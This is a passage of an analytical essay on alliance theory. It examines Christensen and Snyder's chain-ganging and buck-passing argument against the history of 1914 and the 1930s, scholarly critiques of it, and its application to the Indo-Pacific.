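An ally with an alternative partner has less to fear from desertion. Suppose another protector would limit B's loss from fighting without A to 40 instead of 100. B would then go to war unless it thought the chance of A deserting it was at least 33%, about twice the earlier figure. A would also be more reluctant to threaten B, since B could leave. More great powers could therefore weaken restraint even in unequal alliances, because a small state would have more protectors to choose from.

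Restraint may also fail if the ally expects disaster from doing nothing. Suppose that B has no other protector but believes it will lose 60 by staying at home, perhaps because it is declining while its rival grows. With the original gain of 20 and loss of 100, B would stay at home only if it thought the chance of its ally staying out was above about 67%. B might therefore go to war even if it thought its ally would probably stay out.

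## When states chain themselves to allies and when they leave the fighting to others

Waltz's theory allows for both chain-ganging and buck-passing when there are several great powers, so it cannot predict which mistake a particular state will make. Christensen and Snyder noted that this was also hard to reconcile with his view that states learn how to behave because the international system rewards some policies and punishes others. It is hard to see what states would learn if the system pushes them equally towards two opposite policies.

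Waltz mainly wanted to show that two great powers are safer than many, and his argument held whether states made the mistake of chaining themselves to allies or of leaving the fighting to others. Scholars who applied his work to foreign policy needed to know which mistake to expect. One of them, Barry Posen, suggested in a single paragraph of a 1984 book that it depended on whether leaders thought attack or defence had the advantage. They thought attack did before 1914 and defence did in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder worked out the reasoning behind this suggestion, drawing on *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978). That paper deals with how one state's efforts to protect itself leave others less secure, a problem that eases when technology or geography makes conquest hard.

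### Committing early or waiting

The rule that A joins a war when q × L exceeds C shows why beliefs about attack and defence matter. Suppose again that losing B would cost A 100 and that the war would cost it 30. A's leaders might put B's chances of survival as follows (the figures are invented):

| | A believes attack is easy | A believes defence is strong |
|---|---|---|
| B fights alone | 20% | 90% |
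| A helps at once | 70% | 95% |
| A helps after two months | 25% | 95% |

If attack is easy, helping at once raises B's chances by 50 percentage points, which is worth 50 to A, so A joins. Help that arrives two months later is worth only 5. A therefore has to commit before it knows who started the war or how far the rival means to go. If defence is strong, A's help is worth 5 whenever it comes, so A can wait. It may even gain by waiting, because a rival that wins a long war of attrition will be exhausted while A is still at full strength.

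Even so, a belief in attack leads to chain-ganging only when prompt help could still save the ally.

Christensen and Snyder based their predictions on what leaders believed, because the beliefs of both periods turned out to be wrong. They suggested two sources for such beliefs. Leaders tend to expect the next war to resemble the last big one, and armies free of civilian control tend to prefer offensive plans. Their table combines these beliefs with the number of great powers:

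| | Perceived defensive advantage (from civilian control or defensive lessons of history) | Perceived offensive advantage (from military autonomy or offensive lessons of history) |
|---|---|---|
| Multipolarity | Buck-passing | Chain-ganging |
| Bipolarity | Neither | Neither |

The bottom row follows Waltz, who thought a superpower could do without its small allies. It also cannot pass the buck to them, because they could not hold off the other superpower alone. Christensen and Snyder attribute Cold War exceptions to perceptions and domestic politics. The top row assumes "checkerboard" geography, in which a state's neighbours are its enemies and its enemies' neighbours are its friends.

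### Plans and promises before 1914

Van Evera argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that a faith in attack spread through Europe in the decades before the First World War. Its most important product was the Schlieffen Plan, under which Germany would defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia.

Alfred von Schlieffen, the general behind the plan, knew that firepower favoured entrenched defenders and that railways helped a country defend its own territory. But he thought that an attacker could go round the trenches, that Germany's central position would let it use the railways to beat its enemies one at a time, and that Russia's slow mobilisation would give it the time. He also overrated the French, who he believed would overrun Germany's western defences if most of the German army went east. His mentor, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, had planned to stand on the defensive against France and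 make a limited attack on Russia, which might have kept a war in the east local. Schlieffen's plan ruled that out. It also left few German troops facing Russia at the start of a war, so Germany needed Austria-Hungary's army more than before, even though the number of great powers had not changed.

France gave Russia only lukewarm support in a crisis over Bosnia in 1909, and Russia was just as lukewarm in 1911 when France confronted Germany over Morocco. After that, French leaders resolved to do almost anything to tighten the alliance. Their chance came in November 1912, when Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army to stop Serbia from gaining too much from a victory over Turkey. Russia's leaders had just learned that their military stocks were too low for a war, and they wanted to avoid escalation. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Christensen and Snyder cite, thought that they were looking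 for an excuse not to escalate and kept trying to get the French premier, Raymond Poincaré, to refuse to back them. Poincaré instead told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". His defence minister scolded the Russian military attaché for Russia's weak response.

This is good evidence of unconditional support but an odd example of chain-ganging. A state in a chain gang follows its ally reluctantly, whereas the French seem to have been keener than the Russians. Some French officials even hoped that war would begin in the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to fight. Christensen and Snyder attributed the change in French policy mainly to the belief, after 1911, that war with Germany was close to inevitable, rather than to faith in attack. They ranked the expectation of a quick decision second, though it does explain why France wanted Russian help so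 early and offered to pay for the railways to speed it up. In 1910 a French attaché had predicted that the first battles would probably settle the campaign by the twentieth or thirtieth day after mobilisation.

Russia fits the theory better. As late as 1910, its general staff expected Germany to send its main force east in a war over the Balkans, yet Russian officers refused to promise France a quick offensive. They wanted to mobilise fully first, which would have put them two weeks behind the French. After about 1911, they came to believe that Germany would almost certainly attack France first. Some Russians advised letting the French do the early fighting, but the planners began to worry that France would collapse and make a separate peace, leaving Germany free to turn east, so they accepted the French timetable.

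In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilised and before the attacking units had their supply trains. The Germans moved two army corps from the west to meet the attack, which may have helped France a little at the battle of the Marne. They also encircled and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Many writers had blamed this haste on French money, but Christensen and Snyder cite Soviet archival research that traced it to the fear that the war in the west would be decided quickly.

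Britain was the exception. It could rely on the Channel, its fleet and its empire, so it could wait to see how the first battles went. It initially limited its commitment to an expeditionary force of about four divisions. British strategists hoped to have the strongest army left when peace was made. They abandoned this approach only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion and Russia seemed likely to drop out of the war.

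### Waiting for others in 1938 and 1939

By the late 1930s, Europe's leaders had lived through the trench warfare of 1914–18 and expected another war like it. Stalin thought France and Britain could hold out against Germany for a long time without him. General D. G. Pavlov, back from the Spanish Civil War, had persuaded him that massed tanks could not win quick victories. In 1938 the Soviet Union promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did too. France would have done most of the fighting because it bordered Germany, while Poland lay between the German and Soviet armies. When France collapsed in 1940, according to Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

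Christensen and Snyder compared Stalin's position at the end of 1939 with Russia's at the end of 1913. Both times, war with Germany was likely eventually, Germany would probably attack France first, and Russia had reason to delay for two or three years while its strength grew. Imperial Russia rushed to help France, but Stalin waited. Christensen and Snyder argued that he would probably have attacked too if he had known that Germany could conquer France in a month.

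French policy is more puzzling, because France refused to fight on good terms in 1938 and agreed to fight on bad ones a year later:

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions available in the west | 8 | 35 |
| Bunkers on Germany's western defensive line | 517 | 11,283 |
| Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions | Available as allies | Lost |
| Britain's position | No help in a war for Czechoslovakia | Guarantee to Poland and a growing army |

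Only Britain's position had improved from France's point of view. French leaders believed they would lose a long war alone but could win a defensive one with full British help, so they followed Britain into guaranteeing Poland. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, expected Poland to fall whatever France did, but he wanted the Poles to hold out for about six months so that British troops could start to arrive.

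Gamelin's estimates also changed with his audience. During the Munich crisis of 1938, he warned French politicians that attacking Germany's western defences would be "a modernized Somme", after the battle of 1916, but told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder conceded that the French wish to pass the buck often shaped the military estimates, whereas in their theory the estimates should shape the policy. They still thought the estimates reflected a real belief that France and Britain together could stalemate Germany again. That is plausible, but France is still a much weaker case for the theory than the Soviet Union.

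Britain again tried to contribute as little as it safely could. The war minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, even proposed announcing that no British army would ever go to the Continent, so that the French would extend their fortifications to the sea and stop trying to lure Britain in. Most of his colleagues disagreed, because Germany might then use the Low Countries as a base for bombing Britain.

Confidence in defence can make a state more willing to commit itself, which complicates the theory. At Munich, Chamberlain gave way partly because he feared air attack. By mid-1939, after Britain had shifted money from bombers to fighters, he thought a German air attack would probably fail, so he could promise to defend Poland with less fear of the consequences. In terms of the joining rule, strong defences around an ally lower q, because the ally can manage without help, and this makes a state more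 likely to wait. Strong defences at home lower C, which makes the state more likely to fight.

### Two wrong beliefs

The trench warfare of 1914–18 showed that great powers were hard to conquer, but the fall of France in 1940 showed that conquest could be easy. Christensen and Snyder therefore held that the war escalated in 1914 because leaders thought states were vulnerable, and dragged on because states were actually hard to conquer. In the 1930s, Hitler's opponents failed to see how much he could gain by conquering isolated states one at a time. By 1941, 40% of German steel came from outside the country's 1937 borders.

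This is a difficulty for a structural theory. If the table used the real balance between attack and defence, it would predict buck-passing in 1914 and chain-ganging in 1939, the reverse of what happened. The number of great powers was also much the same both times. Only beliefs about the balance predict what happened, and those beliefs came from memories of earlier wars and from relations between generals and politicians.

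Christensen and Snyder replied that misperception was already part of Waltz's theory, since he regarded miscalculation as the basic problem of multipolarity. But as they admitted, he meant the random mistakes that governments make in a complicated world. In 1914 most of the continental powers made the same mistake, and multipolarity does not explain why. Waltz's claim still holds in part, since such a mistake does more damage when great powers depend on each other and so act on it together.

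The 1880s are also a problem for the table. Europe was multipolar and people increasingly thought that defence was strong, so the table implies buck-passing and trouble like that of the 1930s, but there was no major war. Christensen and Snyder suggested that Germany attacked no one because each of its opponents looked impregnable on its own, though they allowed that Bismarck's limited aims and diplomatic skill may have helped. In the 1930s, by contrast, the states that wanted to keep the peace had more faith in defence than the aggressor did. It therefore matters who believes that defence is strong, which the table doesn't include.

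### Other explanations

Christensen and Snyder considered several other reasons why the great powers behaved so differently before the two wars. Ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union is an obvious one, but republican France had managed a tight alliance with the tsar. Another is that the new states of Eastern Europe separated the Soviet Union from Germany. Stalin had a common border with Hitler from September 1939 and still waited. (This is not a clean test, because by then the two had signed a non-aggression pact.)

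Germany was also stronger relative to France and Britain than in 1914. Christensen and Snyder answered that weakness makes a state wait behind its defences only if it trusts them. If it thinks attacking has the advantage, it has reason to strike first. They also rejected the idea that states fight when they expect to be attacked next and pass the buck when they expect to be attacked later. They noted that Russia tightened its alliance with France just as it became convinced that France would be attacked first.

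Christensen and Snyder thought fear of casualties was not enough to explain why states left the fighting to others. It overlaps with their own explanation, because people who expect strong defences also expect slow and bloody wars. But bloodshed did not trouble Stalin, and if France had cared only about saving lives, it would have left Poland alone and hoped that Hitler went east.

Christensen and Snyder give a weak answer to one remaining rival explanation, that statesmen in the 1930s avoided firm commitments because they thought tight alliances had caused the last war. They found little evidence for this, but said they had not looked into it closely. It is hard to separate from their own explanation, because statesmen could have drawn both lessons from the same war. Uncertainty may also explain why states avoided commitments. It fits Britain's wish to wait until Hitler's intentions were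 clear, and Shirkey and Savic (2017) later built a dynamic model of balancing and buck-passing around it, which they applied to Western Europe in the 1930s.

### The dispute over amended theories

Two wars are a weak test, especially of a theory designed to explain them. The political scientist James Morrow looked further back and found that people in the 1860s also thought attack had the advantage. The theory should therefore have predicted chain-ganging, but the other threatened states did not rush to help when Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. One hypothesis in MIT lecture notes on the 1870 war is that Prussia saw an opportunity because Britain, Russia and Austria, unusually, failed to counterbalance it.

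Christensen (1997), in *Perceptions and alliances in Europe, 1865–1940*, covered a longer period and revised the argument. He now asked how strong leaders thought the various states were, as well as whether they believed in attack or defence. This could help explain a case like 1870, since a government that expects France to hold its own has no need to hurry, however much it believes in attack. Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, also give some reason to treat perceived strength as a separate variable. They modelled how German leaders before 1914 perceived the distribution of power, on the view that their perceptions could differ from the actual distribution. But the revision requires much more knowledge of what each government was thinking, and Waltz's simple count of great powers explains less.

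John Vasquez thought amendments like these were rescuing a failing theory. He used a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged a series of related theories by whether each new version predicts something new or only explains away the last one's failures. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, Vasquez (1997) complained that realists (scholars who explain world politics mainly by the struggle for power and security) kept changing their theories and patching flaws with extra propositions. He also complained that they would not name a version whose failure would count against realism, and that they had few strong findings.

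Vasquez developed the charge against Christensen and Snyder in a later book, *The Power of Power Politics*. Waltz had written that states will balance power if they want to survive and have no government above them. Both conditions held in the 1930s, so Vasquez treated the failure to balance against Hitler as evidence against Waltz. He argued that once Christensen and Snyder had labeled that failure buck-passing and put it in a table, realists could count it as support and claim success whether states balanced, chained themselves to allies or passed the buck.

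Vasquez also doubted that anyone could measure the new variable. Jack Levy had tried and failed to establish whether attack or defence had the advantage in various historical periods. Beliefs about that advantage are no easier to measure, because they differ within a government and between weapons. In 1938 a French general feared that Germany would wipe out his air force within days, while his colleagues trusted their fortifications. Britain was also slower to commit politically to fighting in 1914 than in 1939, which seems to be the opposite of what the theory predicts.

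Christensen and Snyder (1997), in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances*, answered that their version passes Lakatos's test because it explains more than the original, does so economically, works in new areas and does not contradict the original's core assumptions. Vasquez reports that they also proposed a simpler measure, whether leaders expected a short war or a war of attrition, and noted that Britain was slower to send troops in 1939 than in 1914. Vasquez thought expectations about the length of a war might reflect overconfidence or the lessons of the previous war, which would move the explanation even further from power.

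Christensen and Snyder have the stronger argument about whether their theory can be proved wrong. A great power that expected a long war of attrition and still gave an ally unconditional support from the first day would count against it, and Vasquez granted that their proposition is falsifiable in principle. His complaint is more convincing as a criticism of realism in general. His objection about evidence is stronger, because testing the theory requires a record of what leaders believed before they chose their policy, and Gamelin's two briefings show how easily the policy can come before the belief.

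### The Indo-Pacific

Richey's *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* (2020) applied the theory to America's allies in Asia. He expected rivalry between the United States and China to leave them less room to hedge, so that in a conflict they would have to choose between following and holding back. He thought they were more likely to pass the buck because he judged defence to be stronger in the region. Buck-passing would at least give outsiders such as the European Union more time to adjust. It would be less welcome in Washington, where the Biden administration's China strategy, as the Stimson Center's *The Elusive Indo-Pacific Coalition* described it, was an attempt to lead a group of allies willing to share the burden.

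The theory may apply less well to East Asia. Christensen and Snyder wrote about great powers on a crowded continent, and warned that their checkerboard reasoning is less useful where sea and air power matter most. They named East Asia as a place to study the difference. Most of America's allies there are also far weaker than the United States, so neither side of these alliances resembles France or Russia in 1914.

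Even the number of great powers is in dispute. The United States Studies Centre's *Introduction* to a discussion of multipolarity reports that China's government describes Asia as bipolar and the world as multipolar, and that many people agree. If Asia is bipolar, the bottom row of the table applies and there should be no structural pressure towards either mistake. Nuclear weapons add to the uncertainty. Christensen and Snyder thought these weapons might make every great power too hard to conquer, as in the 1880s, but that states with small and vulnerable arsenals might still need allies.

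Mark Katz defended buck-passing in a 2024 article listed on E-IR's *Buck-passing* page, arguing that the United States could contain its rivals at lower cost by leaving the task to other states than by continuing to answer every threat itself. That depends on whether those states are capable of it, and Stalin misjudged France's ability to contain Germany.

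## Whether alliances dragged Europe into war in 1914

Waltz's main example of a reckless ally was Austria-Hungary in the summer of 1914. He thought Germany had to follow it to avoid being left alone in the middle of Europe, and that Russia had to follow France because a German victory over France would have been a defeat for Russia. Since Waltz had this war in mind when he made the argument, evidence from 1914 that fits the argument supports it only weakly, while evidence that doesn't fit would damage it more.

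If chain-ganging explains the war, at least one great power should have wanted peace, tried or wished to restrain its ally, and fought only because it needed to keep that ally. Other explanations don't require such a power. Leaders may have wanted war, fought for their own country's prestige, or backed an ally because they expected the other side to back down. In any of these cases, the alliances could have been as tight as Waltz thought without dragging any country into the war.

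The crisis lasted less than six weeks:

| Date in 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its full support |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum |
| 24–25 July | Russia's ministers and tsar agree in principle to mobilise part of the army if Austria-Hungary attacks Serbia |
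| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29–30 July | Russia orders a partial and then a general mobilisation |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |
| 6 August | Austria-Hungary declares war on Russia |

### Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary

On 5 July Count Alexander Hoyos, an aide to the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, arrived in Berlin. He brought a memorandum recommending a military solution to the Serbian problem and a letter in which Emperor Franz Joseph asked what Germany would do. Kaiser Wilhelm II hesitated briefly and then promised full support, even in the unlikely event of war with Russia. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, agreed the next day, and both men urged immediate action. Historians call this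 promise the "blank cheque".

Zagare (2009), in *After Sarajevo*, asked why Germany would give a weaker power so much control over German policy. Germany had let a treaty with Russia lapse in 1890 and later alienated Britain by building a large battle fleet, so by 1914 Austria-Hungary was its only reliable partner. Bethmann thought that if Germany did nothing, Austria-Hungary might leave the alliance or collapse.

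Zagare modelled the decision as a game. Austria-Hungary first chooses whether to give way or stand firm. If it stands firm, Germany chooses whether to support it, and support leads to war. If Germany refuses, Austria-Hungary must give way, and then either stays in the alliance or looks for another partner. Germany does not know whether Austria-Hungary would leave, and Austria-Hungary does not know whether Germany would rather fight than lose its ally.

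The game has four plausible equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Zagare ruled out two using historical evidence. In one, Austria-Hungary gives way because it expects Germany to desert it, which does not fit a government that mostly wanted to fight Serbia. In the other, Austria-Hungary sometimes bluffs about leaving, but this requires the Germans to think their ally is probably loyal, and Bethmann did not. In the remaining two, Germany either supports its ally completely or gives it nothing, which makes an unconditional promise less strange than it looks.

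Zagare's game is the best formal case for Waltz's reading of the blank cheque, Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary, but it assumes that Germany was reluctant to fight. In the game, Germany always prefers Austria-Hungary's humiliation to war and fights only to keep its ally. Zagare showed that a government with these preferences could reasonably make such a promise, but historians have to establish whether the German government had them.

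The game also leaves out Russia's choice, which matters a good deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that German leaders rate the harm from losing Austria-Hungary at 100, from a war with Russia at 50, and from a small war against Serbia at 0. If supporting Austria-Hungary makes war with Russia certain, they should do so only if refusing carries more than a 50% risk of losing their ally. If they see an 80% chance that Russia will stay out, the expected harm from support falls to 10, and a risk of just over 10% is enough. Leaders who are optimistic about Russia may therefore make the same promise as leaders who depend desperately on their ally.

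There is plenty of evidence that German leaders expected Russia to stay out. The Kaiser said on 5 July that Russia was in no way prepared for war, and Bethmann admitted afterwards that he had not expected it to intervene. Russia had also backed down in 1909, when Germany threatened war over Austria-Hungary's 1908 annexation of Bosnia. In a companion article, *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, Zagare (2009) concluded that a general war came because Germany and Austria-Hungary both believed Russia would stand aside. He called the war unintended in a sense, but not accidental. On this account, German leaders were gambling in early July rather than resigning themselves to following Austria-Hungary into a great war.

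Germany had also restrained Austria-Hungary before, by declining to back it during the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913. Each time, Austria-Hungary held back and remained in the alliance. Zagare thought a refusal would probably have worked again in 1914. Franz Joseph preferred a peaceful solution, Berchtold was not set on acting alone, and the Hungarian premier, István Tisza, who could veto a war, had doubts. This fits poorly with the idea that a cautious power cannot restrain a more aggressive ally. The earlier refusals had left the alliance shaky, so German leaders could reasonably worry about a third, but in 1914 they told Austria-Hungary to hurry instead of trying to restrain it.

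### Whether Germany wanted a larger war

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. In his view, an unstable regime pursued an aggressive policy and wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming in about 1917. If he was right, Austria-Hungary did not drag Germany into the war. The essay from E-International Relations adopts a version of this view, attributing the outbreak to coordinated aggression by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Tierney drew on recent work on the war's origins to reject the claim that chain-ganging caused the war.

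Scholars still disagree about Fischer. In the *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum on "New Light on 1914?"* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg argued that Fischer had overstated his evidence, that French and Russian leaders also thought about fighting before it was too late, and that the Germans were partly reacting to Russian moves. Dale Copeland replied that the parallel was misleading because Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, whereas France and Russia would have preferred peace or a negotiated settlement and mobilised only because they saw that war was coming within days. Stephen Schuker largely agreed with Copeland and added that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile.

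Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, did not consider German fears of a rearmed Russia unreasonable, but some Germans at the time did. Herwig (2011) reported in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* that the banker Max Warburg told the Kaiser a week before the assassination that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace. Herwig nonetheless held that the Kaiser's inner circle chose war after a full analysis, believing that time was against Germany and that only war would keep it a great power.

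Germany's fear of decline is hard to separate from its fear of losing Austria-Hungary, since it would have declined faster without its ally. But a government that fears only the loss of its ally should welcome a settlement that leaves the ally intact, while one that wants to fight a rising rival while it still can should be disappointed.

Recent historians have generally spread the blame more widely. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, Levy and Vasquez, 2014) describes the erosion of the view that Germany was fully responsible. Research now shows a more culpable Serbia, a more desperate Austria-Hungary, a more assertive Russia and a more aggressive Franco-Russian alliance, though Germany remains central. These findings give little support to Waltz's account of reluctant allies dragged into war, because they suggest that several governments took risks willingly.

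### Russia and Serbia

The Russian Council of Ministers met on 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. To defuse the crisis, the ministers decided to ask Austria-Hungary for more time and to urge Serbia to accept as many of the demands as possible. If the Austrians invaded anyway, they would advise the Serbs not to resist. They also agreed in principle to mobilise part of the army and navy if Austrian troops marched on Belgrade. Tsar Nicholas II approved this the next day and ordered preparations for war throughout the empire.

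Russia therefore wanted peace and urged restraint on Serbia, the state it was protecting. These are two of the three marks of chain-ganging. The third is missing because Serbia was a small state, and Russia did not need its army to survive a war with Germany. No treaty obliged Russia to fight for Serbia either. Herwig attributes the Russian decision to a fear that abandoning Serbia would destroy Russia's prestige and standing as a great power.

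Waltz explained why Germany followed Austria-Hungary and why Russia would follow France, but France did not march first. He did not explain why Russia acted in support of Serbia, which linked a Balkan war to the two alliances. Near-equality between allies cannot explain Russia's decision, because Russia and Serbia were about as unequal as a superpower and a minor ally in the Cold War.

Prestige was a real motive, but Russia still had a choice. It had retreated in 1909. During the First Balkan War, its government told the French that it would not fight even if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, as Gartzke and Lupu recount in *Trading on Preconceptions*. Russia remained a great power after both retreats. Another retreat might have damaged it more, and by 1914 its leaders evidently thought so, but they were still deciding how much humiliation to accept.

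Russia's leaders also had some choice about how far to mobilise. On 27 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the French and British ambassadors that Germany would not mobilise if Russia did so only against Austria-Hungary. Officials in St Petersburg generally understood that full mobilisation was likely to mean war with Germany. The tsar backed away from it on 29 July, but his advisers changed his mind the next day. Trachtenberg took the Russian moves, and the secrecy around them, as evidence that Russia's leaders knew what they were risking.

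### Germany's last attempt at restraint

The best evidence that Austria-Hungary dragged Germany into war comes from the end of July. Once Russia had begun to mobilise, German leaders thought Russian intervention much more likely than Austrian leaders did. The Kaiser had proposed that Austria-Hungary halt in Belgrade and occupy it only until Serbia kept its promises. On 29 July, Bethmann hinted strongly that Austria-Hungary should talk directly to Russia, and then urged it to accept mediation. The Austrians ignored these pleas and decided to mobilise against Russia. According to Zagare, Germany had lost control of its ally.

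For a day or two, Germany looks like Waltz's reluctant follower. Its leaders saw a great war coming and asked their ally to stop, without success. On 30 July, Bethmann warned the Austrians that Germany would refuse to be drawn into a world war if they ignored its advice. But this warning came more than three weeks after German leaders had promised full support, and they did not carry it out. While Bethmann pressed the Austrians to accept mediation, the chief of the German General Staff, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, was urging them to mobilise against Russia. Trachtenberg noted that the Germans had waited until the end to show real interest in a settlement. He explained the delay by the logic of bargaining, in which the danger of war makes states compromise. Someone who agrees with Copeland could instead read the late pleas as an attempt to make Russia look responsible.

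The declarations of war are hard to reconcile with chain-ganging. Germany, supposedly dragged in by Austria-Hungary, declared war on Russia five days before its ally did. It hurried because its war plans required a quick attack on France before Russia was ready, so it did not wait to find out whether Austria-Hungary was in danger of defeat. Within a week, Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia had led to a German invasion of Belgium that nobody in Vienna had requested.

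### France and Britain

French leaders depended on Russia. Herwig writes that they were mortally afraid of fighting Germany alone again, and feared failing to meet their commitment to their ally. Such fears can lead to chain-ganging. The political scientist Timothy Crawford, quoted in E-International Relations, makes the strongest case that this happened. He argues that France and Germany both threatened to abandon their allies, but that neither could do it without "writing their own death warrant in the long run".

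Yet there is little sign that France tried to hold Russia back in 1914, and Poincaré, now president, had promised two years earlier to fight if Russia did. By August France had little left to decide, since the critical decisions on the Franco-Russian side were made in St Petersburg. Zagare treats France as a relatively minor player, citing the historian Joachim Remak's judgement that it was the nation least responsible for the war. Germany then declared war on France, and Poincaré's government used the German attack to avoid asking parliament for a formal vote. France might have stayed out if it had deserted Russia early enough, but it would have risked facing Germany alone later. France needed Russia as much as Waltz supposed, though it does not seem to have followed Russia unwillingly.

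Britain fits the description best, although no military alliance bound it to France or Russia. Its agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 had settled colonial disputes. On 24 July the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed that Britain, Germany, France and Italy mediate between Russia and Austria-Hungary. The City of London opposed intervention, and the Cabinet was divided. Herwig describes a "resolute minority" around Grey that produced a "reluctant majority" for war. The German invasion of Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839, made that majority easier to produce, but the underlying fear was that a victorious Germany would control ports on the Channel.

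Britain's entry into the war has all three marks of chain-ganging. Its government wanted peace, tried to mediate, and fought because it could not let France fall. The case is mild because France had been less reckless than Austria-Hungary, and Britain at first sent only a small army. It also shows that dependence can pull a state into a war even without an alliance treaty.

### What the treaties required

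Herwig argues that treaties did not compel any of the decisions for war. The agreement between France and Russia was the least ambiguous, but it concerned mobilisation, and none of the others required what the governments did:

| State | What its agreements required | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Help Austria-Hungary if an Entente power attacked without provocation | Promised support in advance and fought |
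| Italy | Help its allies against unprovoked attack | Stayed neutral, then joined the Entente in 1915 |
| Romania | Help Austria-Hungary against unprovoked attack | Stayed neutral, then attacked Austria-Hungary in 1916 |
| Russia | No obligation to fight for Serbia | Mobilised when Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia |
| France | Mobilise if a member of the Triple Alliance mobilised | Mobilised, and fought when Germany attacked |
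| Britain | No obligation to fight for France or Russia | Fought after Germany invaded Belgium |

Italy's leaders said that Austria-Hungary had provoked the war by attacking Serbia, so the Triple Alliance did not apply. The chief of the Italian General Staff, Alberto Pollio, did not know what the treaty required and had offered troops to the Austrians as late as April 1914. Romania, tied to Austria-Hungary by a secret treaty of 1883, used similar reasoning. Germany could have interpreted its obligations the same way.

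Herwig's point weakens the popular idea that treaties set off the war automatically more than it weakens Waltz's view that states follow their allies out of need. Herwig goes further and says that leaders did not critically raise the question of alliances in any major capital. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of French fears, or with Hoyos's trip to Berlin, whose only purpose was to find out what an ally would do.

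Italy is a problem for Waltz in another way. He counted it as a great power and wrote of the approximate equality of partners in the Triple Alliance, yet Italy let both partners fight without it and then changed sides. A good explanation is that Italy did not depend on Austria-Hungary's survival and even coveted some of its territory. But this explains Italy's behaviour by its particular interests rather than by the number of great powers, which was the same for Italy as for Germany.

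### Allies with less to lose

Gartzke and Lupu (2011), in *Economic Interdependence and the First World War*, offer a different account of how allies pulled the great powers in. They argue that the fighting began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were less integrated into the world economy than their main partners. This is their reply to the many scholars who treat 1914 as proof that trade does not prevent war, since Europe's economies were closely linked. The closely linked powers of western Europe had repeatedly settled their disputes without fighting, while disputes in the Balkans, where states had less trade to lose, usually ended in war.

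Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock in 1906, and Serbia found other customers, so the two countries had little trade left to protect by 1914.

The alliances connected the two regions. *Trading on Preconceptions*, the published version of the argument, argues that each Balkan crisis gave Germany and Russia a reason to tighten their commitments. Germany had failed to support Austria-Hungary in 1913, so its leaders were anxious not to disappoint their ally again, and Russia had similar worries about Serbia. Each promised more in the hope of making the other side back down, but the promises also gave the weaker partners more control over whether there would be a war. Because either Germany or Russia had always retreated in the end, everyone grew too confident that someone would do so again.

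The number of great powers cannot explain why a general war broke out in 1914 and not during the crises of 1909, 1912 or 1913, because Europe had the same great powers throughout. A run of crises that made retreat harder each time is at least the right kind of explanation. Waltz would not have objected much, since he said that his theory explains why wars recur, not why particular wars are fought. But that makes it hard to use one particular war as the main evidence for his theory.

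Gartzke and Lupu call the effect of these commitments "chain-ganging", but Waltz used the term for a different process. He blamed near-equality among allies, whereas in their account a weaker partner relies on the strength of a stronger one. Their account also does not easily explain Germany's behaviour in July. A state whose trade gives it strong reasons to avoid war might promise too much to an ally, but it is less clear why it would then urge that ally to attack quickly. The belief that a fast, local war would keep Russia out explains the urging, but this explanation again depends on miscalculation.

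### Outbreak, spread and what survives

In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Snyder and Christensen replied to Tierney that they had set out to explain only the war's spread. They said he had wrongly attributed to them the idea that states lose all volition and end up in conflicts they did not choose.

Their original article mostly supports them. Christensen and Snyder wrote in 1990 that alliances magnified local disputes into global ones, and they took Germany's aggressive aims as given, so evidence of German aggression does not by itself refute them. But they went beyond the war's spread when they wrote that Germany's military dependence on Austria-Hungary forced it to run risks for its ally, "making the outbreak of an East European war all the more likely". Readers could also understandably take the image of the chain gang to mean that allies lost their freedom to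 choose.

The reply also depends on what Germany wanted. Christensen and Snyder noted that even Fischer's followers accepted that Germany did not want a world war and stumbled into one while trying to make itself secure. If Copeland is right that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, German leaders chose both to start the war and to spread it at least to Russia and France. Dependence on allies would then explain much less.

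Tierney has the stronger case on the outbreak of the war. Austro-Hungarian leaders wanted to fight Serbia, and German leaders encouraged them. The alliance still mattered, because Austria-Hungary would probably have held back without German support. That support made a determined ally bolder, as in the moral hazard argument, but Austria-Hungary did not drag Germany along, because German leaders were not reluctant in early July.

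The original claim holds up better as an explanation of how the war spread. Germany made its promise partly because it feared losing Austria-Hungary, France could not safely abandon Russia, and Britain could not safely abandon France. The claim is weakest in explaining Russia's decision to protect Serbia, without which the rest might not have followed. Russia made that decision because of its prestige and the memory of earlier retreats.

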